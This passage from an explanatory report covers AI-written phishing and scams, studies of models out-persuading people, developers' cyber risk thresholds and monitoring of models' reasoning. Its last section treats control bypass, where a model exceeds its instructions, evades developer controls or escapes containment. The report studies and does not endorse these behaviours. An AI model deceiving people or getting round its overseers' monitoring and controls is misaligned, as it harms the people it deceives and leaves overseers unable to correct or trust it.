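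Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build the trust that these scams need. They recruited volunteers around a university for what they called a study of online relationships. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

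The volunteers trusted the AI partner more, according to standard questionnaires. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded ten people (46%) and the human partner persuaded four (18%).

With so few people, the strength of this result depends on how many of the four who obeyed the human partner were also among the ten who obeyed the AI. If all four were, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. If none were, the p-value is 0.18. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may just have found the productivity app more useful.

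The human partners were also a weak comparison. They took part as part of their normal work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The study suggests that a model can keep up a deception for a week and do better than lightly trained people. It doesn't show that a model can beat an experienced scammer, or that people who install a free app would also hand over their savings.

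### Persuasion against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about experts. Researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other universities first published the preprint in June 2026. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and included models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

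In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The average donation was 6.6 pence higher after a conversation with a canvasser than after a chat about something unrelated, and 21.3 pence higher after a conversation with the model.

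For phishing, how many people act matters more than how much each person gives. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers. Since nobody could give more than £1, these extra donors account for at most 6 pence of the 14.7-pence gap, and the rest came from larger donations. The "three times" result therefore does not mean that a model could get three times as many people to click.

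The models' advantage in the opinion experiments may not fully carry over to email, because they seem to have won mainly by fitting more claims into the conversation. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A phishing email has room for only a few claims, and a scammer pretending to be human can't send 300 words in a second without looking like a machine. The agent in the romance-scam study wrote short messages with deliberate delays, so its success probably had another cause. Volunteers described it as attentive and a good listener.

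Persuading people is also different from deceiving them. The charity was real, the participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and nobody had to believe in a false sender. However, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), so a scammer's lies might go unnoticed in a long chat whether a person or a model wrote them.

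When the researchers contacted participants again months later, in September 2026, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is a bigger problem for a political campaign than for a criminal, who may need the victim to act only once.

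## What does automation change about the scale of phishing?

Automation removes most of the labour that made tailored phishing expensive, so criminals can now research almost anyone. Field figures up to 2026 confirm that attackers use models for phishing, but don't show the surge in successful phishing that we would expect from the lower cost.

### The labour in a tailored message

Before language models, phishers faced a trade-off between bulk messages, which take little effort but few people believe, and tailored ones, which take more labour (Brundage et al., 2018). *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes the same pressure across cybercrime, where attackers save human labour by targeting whatever the largest number of victims have in common and ignoring everything else.

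A model can help choose victims. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment by Seymour and Tully, who used machine learning to pick out social media users who seemed valuable and easy to fool. Their software then wrote to each person about topics from that person's posts.

Agents can also research targets. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) lists company websites, job adverts, code repositories, leaked passwords and supplier relationships among the material agents can summarise. In the Braunschweig experiment, however, a web search found public information about only half of the university's employees.

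Older translation software could produce correct grammar, but models can also match the tone and customs of a region. Jackson and colleagues think this has probably contributed to a worldwide rise in attempted business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to divert a payment. Models can build the fake website too. In one experiment they describe, an old model took 29 seconds on average to do this, but it succeeded less than a third of the time.

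Automated replies and follow-ups may change phishing more than automated writing does. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2012 argument by Cormac Herley that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people answer. This makes sense if a person has to handle every reply, because the scammer wastes hours on anyone who later backs out. If a model handles the replies, people who may back out take the scammer very little effort, so the scammer can send a more convincing first message that draws more answers.

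Even with all these steps automated, criminals still need domain names, servers, accounts to send from and a way to collect the money.

### When an attack pays

The expected profit from one message is

p × v − c

A phishing attack is profitable when v is greater than c/p, where v is what the attacker gains from a success, c is the cost of the message, and p is the chance that the message succeeds. Success means that the attacker obtains the money or the login, so p is lower than the click rate.

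Take an invented case in which 5% of tailored messages succeed:

| Who does the research and writing | Cost per message | Victim must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $10 | $200 |
| A model | $0.10 | $2 |

At $10 per message, a pensioner from whom the attacker could take $150 is not worth the effort. Lowering the cost to 10 cents makes nearly everyone with a bank account worth targeting.

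*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* measured an even lower cost for the text, $0.002 to $0.004 per email, based on the public prices of commercial models. At $0.003 per email and a 5% success rate, an attacker needs to make only 6 cents per victim to cover that cost. However, the figure does not include the cost of sending the emails or of gathering facts about each person, which the researchers supplied.

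Criminal markets give an idea of v, here the value of a stolen company login. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, examined offers from brokers who sell access to hacked networks. An ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. If a phisher could sell every stolen login for $700, they would break even with one success in 70 messages at $10 each, or one in about 233,000 at 0.3 cents each.

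A model can be worth using for phishing even if it writes worse emails than an expert. The researcher in Braunschweig spent seven minutes on each email and got more than twice the models' click rate. At that pace, the researcher would write about 68 emails in an eight-hour day and get about 17 clicks. A model that sent 10,000 emails at its lower click rate would get about 1,000 clicks.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that any attack's chance of success depends on what both the attacker and the defender spend. If AI makes the attacker's spending more effective, targets that used to cost too much become worth attacking. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* applies this to small and medium-sized firms, which criminals can now include in automated campaigns even if no single firm is a valuable target.

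The formula leaves out some limits on profit. A campaign has fixed costs, such as servers and stolen email accounts, which matter more once each message is nearly free. The chance of success also depends on how many other criminals are sending similar messages. If these messages became so common that people grew wary and p fell from 5% to 0.05%, a criminal paying 10 cents per message would again need to take $200 from each victim to break even.

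The attacker also has to keep the money. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million in 2025, 58% of the attempted thefts it acted on. But the team took only 3,900 actions, and the money it froze equaled about 3% of the losses people reported to the FBI that year. Cashing out is therefore hard for large transfers that banks hear about quickly, and probably easier for thousands of minor thefts.

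### Has phishing grown?

If only cost mattered, phishing should have grown sharply, with many new victims losing small amounts. Counts from four organisations can help test this. The FBI collects complaints from the public, and its totals appear in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and in a summary by SOCRadar, a security vendor. Fraud.org also takes complaints and published its figures in *New Report*. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), a nonprofit, counts the attacks it observes, and Verizon records how intruders first got into breached organisations.

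| Organisation | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints about phishing and spoofing (faked sender identities) | 298,878 in 2023, 193,407 in 2024, 191,561 in 2025 |
| Fraud.org | Complaints about phishing and spoofing | Up 85% in 2025 |
| APWG | Phishing attacks observed | 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020, 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025 |
| Verizon | Share of breaches that began with phishing | 16% in both the 2025 and 2026 reports |

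The two sets of complaints point in opposite directions. Both depend on who notices a scam and where they report it, so neither is a good measure of how many messages criminals send.

The APWG's count is closer to a measure of volume. It quadrupled in five years, but that period began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The count rose gradually until an abrupt fall in 2023, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda noted, and seemed to stay stable afterwards. Much of the increase therefore came before criminals had much time to adopt language models.

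Verizon's data are the best evidence about organisations, because they cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon also worked with Anthropic to study 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Phishing made up 44% of the initial access methods these attackers sought AI help with, yet its share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may improve less experienced groups' English without making their attacks succeed more often. Phishing could still be causing more breaches if the total number has grown. Unlike phishing, the exploitation of software flaws has gained share, and it now starts 31% of breaches.

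The data in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) end in November 2025, so they do not show the effects of models released since then. They also exclude fraud against private individuals, where easily produced tailored messages should make the most difference. Pretexting, a related method in which the attacker builds trust through an invented scenario, often by phone, grew to 6% of breaches. Verizon does not attribute this growth to AI.

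The FBI's figure for money lost to phishing rose from just over $70 million in 2024, as cited by Jackson and colleagues, to $216 million in 2025. Because the number of complaints hardly changed, the average loss per complaint rose from about $360 to about $1,130. The many small thefts that the formula makes profitable would tend to lower that average. Better targeting or a few very large cases could explain the increase. Small thefts may also be missing from the data because people who lose $5 seldom contact the FBI.

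The evidence therefore supports only part of the economic argument. Tailored messages now cost very little to produce, and attackers use models to write them. It is unknown whether this has created many more victims among individuals, and evidence up to late 2025 suggests that it has not among organisations. This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's suspicion about the bottleneck, though slow adoption would produce similar figures.

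### What companies' own figures add

Security vendors often report higher numbers. Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* reports that more than a third of the company's incident response cases began with social engineering (tricking people), and phishing accounted for 65% of those. Phishing therefore started at least a fifth of its cases, compared with 16% of Verizon's breaches. The gap may only reflect which victims hire Palo Alto Networks.

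ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports IBM's estimate that attacks involving voice or text-message phishing cost an average of $5.29 million. IBM studied 602 breached organisations, so its average doesn't measure how often such attacks happen or what failed ones cost.

AI developers can directly observe misuse only on their own products. According to OpenAI's reports, as summarised in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, attackers mostly add AI to older methods and gain no fundamentally new abilities. In Anthropic's account data, the use of AI for phishing fell. But a criminal who needs only a convincing email can get one from many other models, including open-weight ones that nobody monitors.

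### Why a message rarely reveals its author

In 2025, the FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time. The 22,364 complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. AI-related business email compromise cost companies just over $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that crime. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI said the AI totals could be too low. Victims can report AI only if they suspect it, and a fake video probably arouses more suspicion than a well-written email.

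Fluent writing is weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote a message, since many criminals write well and a model can imitate bad spelling. Often both contribute to the text. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed, for example, used ChatGPT to polish and translate their messages.

Software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes that can distort counts of AI-written phishing emails. Suppose models wrote 10% of a million phishing emails, and a detector recognises 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the emails that people wrote. It would flag 180,000 emails, half of them written by people, so the estimated share of AI emails would be 18% instead of 10%.

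If the detector stays the same, it measures changes in AI use more reliably than the level of use. Verizon's previous report found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Constant detector errors could not produce a doubling by themselves, so criminals' use of AI probably did grow, whatever its true level. AI developers, by contrast, know when their model wrote a message but usually can't tell whether anyone sent it or whether it worked.

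### Filters, passkeys and training

Filters raise the cost of each phishing email that arrives. Jackson and colleagues note that in the test by Heiding's group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. If a filter did as well in practice, an attacker would have to send about 36 emails for each one delivered. An email that costs 0.3 cents to write would then cost about 11 cents per delivery, still far below the $10 cost that once protected people with little to steal.

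Real filters may do better or worse than this. Thirty-six attempts give an email provider more chances to recognise and block the sender, but an attacker who finds a version that gets through can use it again. Jackson and colleagues also warn that attackers who adapt to the most accurate detectors can fool them, and that these detectors need a lot of computing power. A company also has to run its filter on every legitimate email.

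Another kind of filter runs inside an AI service and detects attempts to produce phishing. One such filter recognised 94% of requests for phishing emails. It does not work against a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

Email filters can't stop phone calls or text messages. In Verizon's data, the median click rate in simulated phishing was about 2% for phone-based methods and 1.4% for email, although the phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

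Passkeys protect against some phishing messages even when the recipient believes them. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that the user's device will use only on the genuine website, so someone fooled by a fake login page has no password to type into it. But an employee may still pay a false invoice, and an attacker may still persuade a help desk to reset an account. Many organisations have yet to secure their logins even with older methods. Verizon found that only 23% of the outside suppliers in its data had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity) on their cloud accounts.

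The evidence that training works is weak. The median click rate in simulations is 1.4%, but there is no untrained group to compare it with, and companies choose how difficult to make their own tests. In Braunschweig, about one in ten employees clicked on the models' personalised emails despite a week's warning of the exercise. A warning is not the same as training, but the result suggests that general alertness has limits. Advice to look for spelling mistakes will also become less useful as models write cleaner text. A rule that staff must phone a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details should stay useful for longer, because it does not require anyone to recognise a fake.

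## How do developers turn test results into risk levels?

Developers use test results as evidence, but they ultimately assign risk levels by judgement. The leading companies' cyber thresholds describe what a dangerous model could do, but do not give a test score that would settle whether a model can do it. Two companies could therefore assign different levels based on the same results.

### From threat scenario to safeguards

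Most developers follow the same five steps. For example, a company may fear that its next model could help a beginner hold a mid-sized engineering firm to ransom. It first writes a threat scenario that specifies the attacker, the target's defences, the steps of the attack and the likely damage. It then sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a beginner through the whole intrusion. Next it picks tests that could reveal this ability, perhaps a cyber range that resembles the firm's network and a trial with beginners. Senior staff use the results to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as stricter access rules or better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

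The Frontier Model Forum compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only a loose guide to danger. A risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood or severity of harm, which is closer to what people care about but very hard to estimate. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would contribute to a particular harmful event, so it depends on realistic scenarios. Capability thresholds are the most common because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than computing power.

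Models can improve substantially between two rounds of testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore provides for alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model reaches the actual risk threshold. For example, a company might consider a model dangerous once it completes 60% of a set of attacks. If the company tests every three months and scores rise by about 10 points between tests, the alert has to be at 50% or lower. An alert at 55% would come too late, because a model that scored 54% in one round could pass 60% before the next.

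When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind and its advisers examine how close the model is to the real threshold. They may add safeguards, or move the alert threshold if they judge the model is still far from dangerous.

No single test is likely to settle a model's risk level, so the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence. Warning signs include finding zero-days, writing complex malware, escalating privileges and attacking a target with extra protection without human help. Companies should also compare the model with the other resources an attacker could use. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough. It also notes that most thresholds concern attackers with little skill and seldom cover expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. GTG-1002, which used Claude for espionage in 2025, was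 one such group.

### The thresholds of four developers

Several companies rewrote their frameworks in 2026. The table uses version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI restated its Critical level in September. The wording of OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold comes from a list the Frontier Model Forum compiled in January. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, so its row may be out of date.

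| Developer and level | Wording, in brief | What it measures | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger attack operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Capability | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Capability | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
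| Anthropic (January 2026) | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Capability | No risk level attached |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Capability, judged by the added harm | Better protection of the model's parameters, and a safety case before general release |
| Meta, High | Release could contribute substantially to a scenario that leads to catastrophe | Outcome | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
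| Meta, Critical | Further development could contribute substantially to such a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and safeguards can't reduce the risk | Outcome | As for High, and development continues only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |

Meta lists three catastrophic outcomes in this field. The first is a much cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The second is harm on that scale from a model that automatically finds and exploits zero-days in popular software, when expert teams would need a month or more on average to find them. The third is fraud, extortion and scams on a scale that causes similar losses.

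The same label can mean different things at different companies. At OpenAI, a model rated Critical is more capable than one rated High. Meta's Critical rating depends largely on whether the danger already arises during development and whether safeguards can reduce it. Meta might therefore give only a High rating to a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, if it could make the model safe to develop and release.

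Google DeepMind has only one cyber level. In April it introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm, though it has not set one for cyber. It recommends protecting a model that reaches the cyber level against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated defence and society's ability to adapt make more expensive protection unnecessary. Before general release, staff must also write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable). These rules on misuse do not require safeguards for use inside the company, whereas OpenAI's Critical level also covers work before release.

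### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts.

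OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra when it suspected danger, rather than working under the old rules until tests proved it. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limits on access to networks and tools. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI had already paused part of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, which caused some of the delays that summer.

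On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. The evidence included its perfect score on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the flaws used in that benchmark during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, and Astra found its two zero-days during this test. Further evidence came from expert tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

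This evidence fits the first condition for Critical better than the second. OpenAI summarised the level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording is a little weaker than the framework's "without human intervention", because it allows a person to choose the target and occasionally correct the model. The condition also requires "many" systems, and the published examples cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have had other, unpublished results.

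In September, there was less public evidence for the second condition, which is that the model can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. AISI's Zero Energy results are more relevant to this condition, but they appeared three months later. An outsider could reasonably have argued that Astra was still at High. OpenAI chose the stricter level and accepted the resulting delays and restrictions.

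OpenAI's announcements attribute the decision on a model's risk level to the company and do not identify the person or committee that made it. Meta's framework assigns this decision to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

OpenAI released Astra in early September despite its Critical rating, having judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk got more refusals.

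OpenAI also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions while customers used it, because a model this skilled could cause harm by exceeding its instructions even if its user meant well. If the monitor flags an action, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, but a task running in another company's software stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

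In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the safety report published with the models. Among outside evaluators, AISI considered GPT-6.2 Astra to be at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in its tests. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold, so the rating did not depend on further improvement.

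This time OpenAI planned to give the version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to people it had separately approved for another programme, Daybreak Red. Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so the rating can't show how much more dangerous one Critical model is than another. thezvi suggests a higher level may be needed.

### Estimating the expected harm

A different approach is to estimate how much harm a model would add. A simple formula is

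expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × loss per success

Here is an invented case for one year:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 30 |
| Success rate | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Successful attacks | 50 | 240 |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $48 million |

The model adds $38 million. The total would have been $16 million if the model had raised only the success rate, and $30 million if it had raised only the number of attempts. Most capability tests measure something like the success rate, so in this case they would miss the larger effect, which is the increase in attempts.

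Developers can also use the formula to decide whether safeguards are good enough. Suppose the company has promised that its model will add no more than $20 million a year in expected harm. If its safeguards limit each actor to 15 attempts, the total falls to $24 million. The model then adds $14 million, which is within the limit.

The inputs are hard to estimate. Developers can get the number of actors from banned accounts and police cases, the number of attempts from reports of attacks, the success rate from cyber ranges, and the loss from crime complaints and surveys of victims. But these sources miss attackers nobody caught and attempts nobody reported, and cyber ranges usually lack live defenders. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also warn that companies may overstate threats in industry reports to increase demand for security products.

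Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of observations. A modestly confident estimate of a 5% success rate might count as 1 success in 20 attempts. If investigators then record 8 successes in 80 real attempts, the combined estimate is 9 in 100, or 9%. A more confident estimate would count as more attempts, so the same new data would change it less.

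Errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the $10 million total could be as low as $0.6 million or as high as $160 million, though all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If a factor of two is the 95% range for each input and the errors are independent, the 95% range for the total is about $2.5 million to $40 million.

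The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than either total. Both columns use the same number of actors and the same loss per success, so errors in those figures do not affect the 4.8-fold increase in harm. They do affect the dollar totals, and so can change whether the model exceeds a dollar limit.

More detailed models estimate the chance of success at each step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues cite 2025 work by Barrett and colleagues, who used MITRE ATT&CK to build such models of AI misuse. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that these models often treat each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes.

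### Why phishing seldom has its own threshold

Developers wrote their frameworks for catastrophes, and a phishing email rarely causes one. Meta includes a harm only if there is a plausible path to it, its effects would be catastrophic, it is impossible today without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. Ordinary phishing fails at least the third criterion, since criminals sent it in bulk long before language models existed. Meta therefore treats phishing as a means to more serious harm. Its framework lists tailored phishing on a massive scale among the abilities that could make a major intrusion cheaper, and mentions phishing again under large-scale fraud.

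Microsoft came closer to setting a phishing threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's January list. Its Medium level, two levels below Critical, included models that help low-skilled attackers with simple phishing by automating part of the work.

Leaving phishing out makes sense if the aim is to prevent the worst single event, but less sense if the aim is to limit total harm. A million people who lose $200 each lose as much in total as a thousand companies that lose $200,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether a threshold should count small gains to many attackers the same way as a large gain to one. However, the available figures do not show that cheaper messages have caused a surge in successful phishing, so developers can argue that other dangers are more urgent.

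Jackson and colleagues think developers focus too much on novel attacks and may overlook gradual improvements in common ones. Their sample threshold covers any change in attackers' methods, and they use phishing as the worked example. A model crosses the threshold if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change those methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if the threat changes rapidly or dramatically. They concede that this wording shares some of the faults they criticise in others. Their main proposal is a method for turning such wording into probabilities.

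The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show how one affects the probability of another. For phishing, the variables include how credible the message is, who is attacking, how many messages the defences detect and how quickly defenders adapt. In a small invented network, a model writes expert-quality messages half the time, and filters stop 60% of all messages. Of the messages that arrive, 6% of the expert-quality ones and 1% of the others succeed, an average of 3.5%. Because only 40% of messages arrive, 1.4% of those sent succeed.

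If a new model writes expert-quality messages 90% of the time, the success rate rises to 2.2% of messages sent. If defenders respond by improving their filters to stop 75% of messages, it falls to about 1.4%. A capability test would record only the first change. Developers can also use the network to work backwards from a result to its likely cause. With the original model, for example, about 86% of the successful messages would have been expert-quality.

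Jackson and colleagues do not propose a number at which phishing becomes intolerable. They regard that as a choice for society, not one that can be made with statistics. Their method depends on regular updates and good data, and good data on phishing are scarce. A network can represent the uncertainty in a small trial, such as the one behind the 54% click rate they cite, but only if its builders do not enter the result as certain.

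### Vague wording, self-assessment and changing thresholds

Critics object that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave too much to the company's judgment. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees, saying that subjective wording may make companies' thresholds hard to compare. It also says there is little agreement on what counts as best practice in security, even though several thresholds refer to well-protected targets.

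Some companies have set numerical thresholds. Jackson and colleagues report that Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. In its 2023 trial framework, OpenAI suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

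The developers explain in their documents why they keep some discretion. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Meta has no fixed set of tests because new abilities require new tests, and it argues that catastrophic outcomes change less over time than the abilities of any particular model. These are good reasons to keep revising the tests but weaker reasons to leave "acceptable" risk undefined, because a company can decide how much harm it would accept before it knows how to measure that harm well.

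*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed outside grading, found this gap at all 12 companies it examined. It assessed their frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall without new science.

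The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a careful company with a brief document could score badly. They did the work at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, and based their criteria on a framework that one of them had helped to write. The grades also predate the 2026 versions of the Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic frameworks.

Self-assessment remains a problem in the newer versions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds the April update better overall but calls its governance section thin and notes that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement. Outside testers such as AISI and Irregular can supply evidence, but a company still chooses the risk level and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, even though it earns money from the release.

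Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Meta's recent changes illustrate the difficulty. In the January list, its first cyber outcome was a fully automated break-in at a company with best-practice security. The current version lowers the threshold by requiring only typical security and a large reduction in cost or effort, but raises it by requiring that the attack also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

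Comparison with competitors can weaken standards too. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but the added risk can accumulate over several. If five releases each add 20% to the existing harm, and every company considers that acceptable, harm ends up at about two and a half times its starting level.

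Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing models with a world without AI. Google DeepMind already does this when it decides whether a model has reached its cyber threshold. It considers rivals' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta's scenarios use a similar baseline to the one Jackson and colleagues recommend.

These documents now have some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. Most of the companies they graded promise major steps, such as pausing development, only with qualifiers like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so these promises would be difficult to violate.

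## Why is control bypass counted as a separate risk?

California, the European Union and several developers treat control bypass, in which a model crosses its limits, as a separate risk from helping criminals because the two problems have different causes and need different safeguards. Customer checks can keep criminals from using a model, but they can't stop it from exceeding its instructions while it works for an honest customer. The main weakness of the separate category is that it has no agreed threshold.

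### Where laws and frameworks draw the line

*California SB 53* (2025) allows the state to fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control.

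Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to always assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both California's law and the EU Code, also has separate categories for cyber offence and loss of control.

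| Text | Cyberattack | Control of the model |
|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | A cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
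| Meta | Cheaper attacks, automated zero-day exploits or mass scams that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | People can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system, and have no feasible way to recover that power |
| OpenAI | Almost the same as the EU Code | Similar to the EU Code, but also includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user" and autonomous crimes such as theft |

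These texts would classify some cases differently. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the work but people approved the key steps. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence fits a large campaign like this, but California's SB 53 might not cover it at all, because the approvals could count as meaningful oversight. An agent that scams people without human supervision commits "theft by false pretense", which SB 53 groups with cyberattacks. OpenAI puts autonomous theft under loss of control, and the EU Code might treat the same scam as harmful manipulation, which includes personalised deception of large populations.

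Loss of control, as the EU and Meta define it, is also much narrower than control bypass. An agent that strays outside its task but stops when its operator tells it to doesn't meet their definitions, because people can still direct it and shut it down. California's phrase "evading the control" could include this agent, but only if there is a material risk of harm on the scale the law specifies.

A separate reporting duty in SB 53 covers something closer to ordinary control bypass. A developer must notify the state within 15 days if a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The duty applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it applies even if nobody was harmed. An agent that openly used a network connection somebody had forgotten to close would probably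 not trigger the duty, because it would not have used deception.

Meta defines its loss-of-control outcomes by which means of control fails. It currently assesses the loss of the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and the loss of the ability to monitor the model in operation. Escape from containment, the closest match to the Hugging Face intrusion, is on a list of emerging risks for which Meta has no threshold yet. Meta assumes that loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm but does not explain how, whereas in its cyber domain it describes how the model's abilities could lead to damage.

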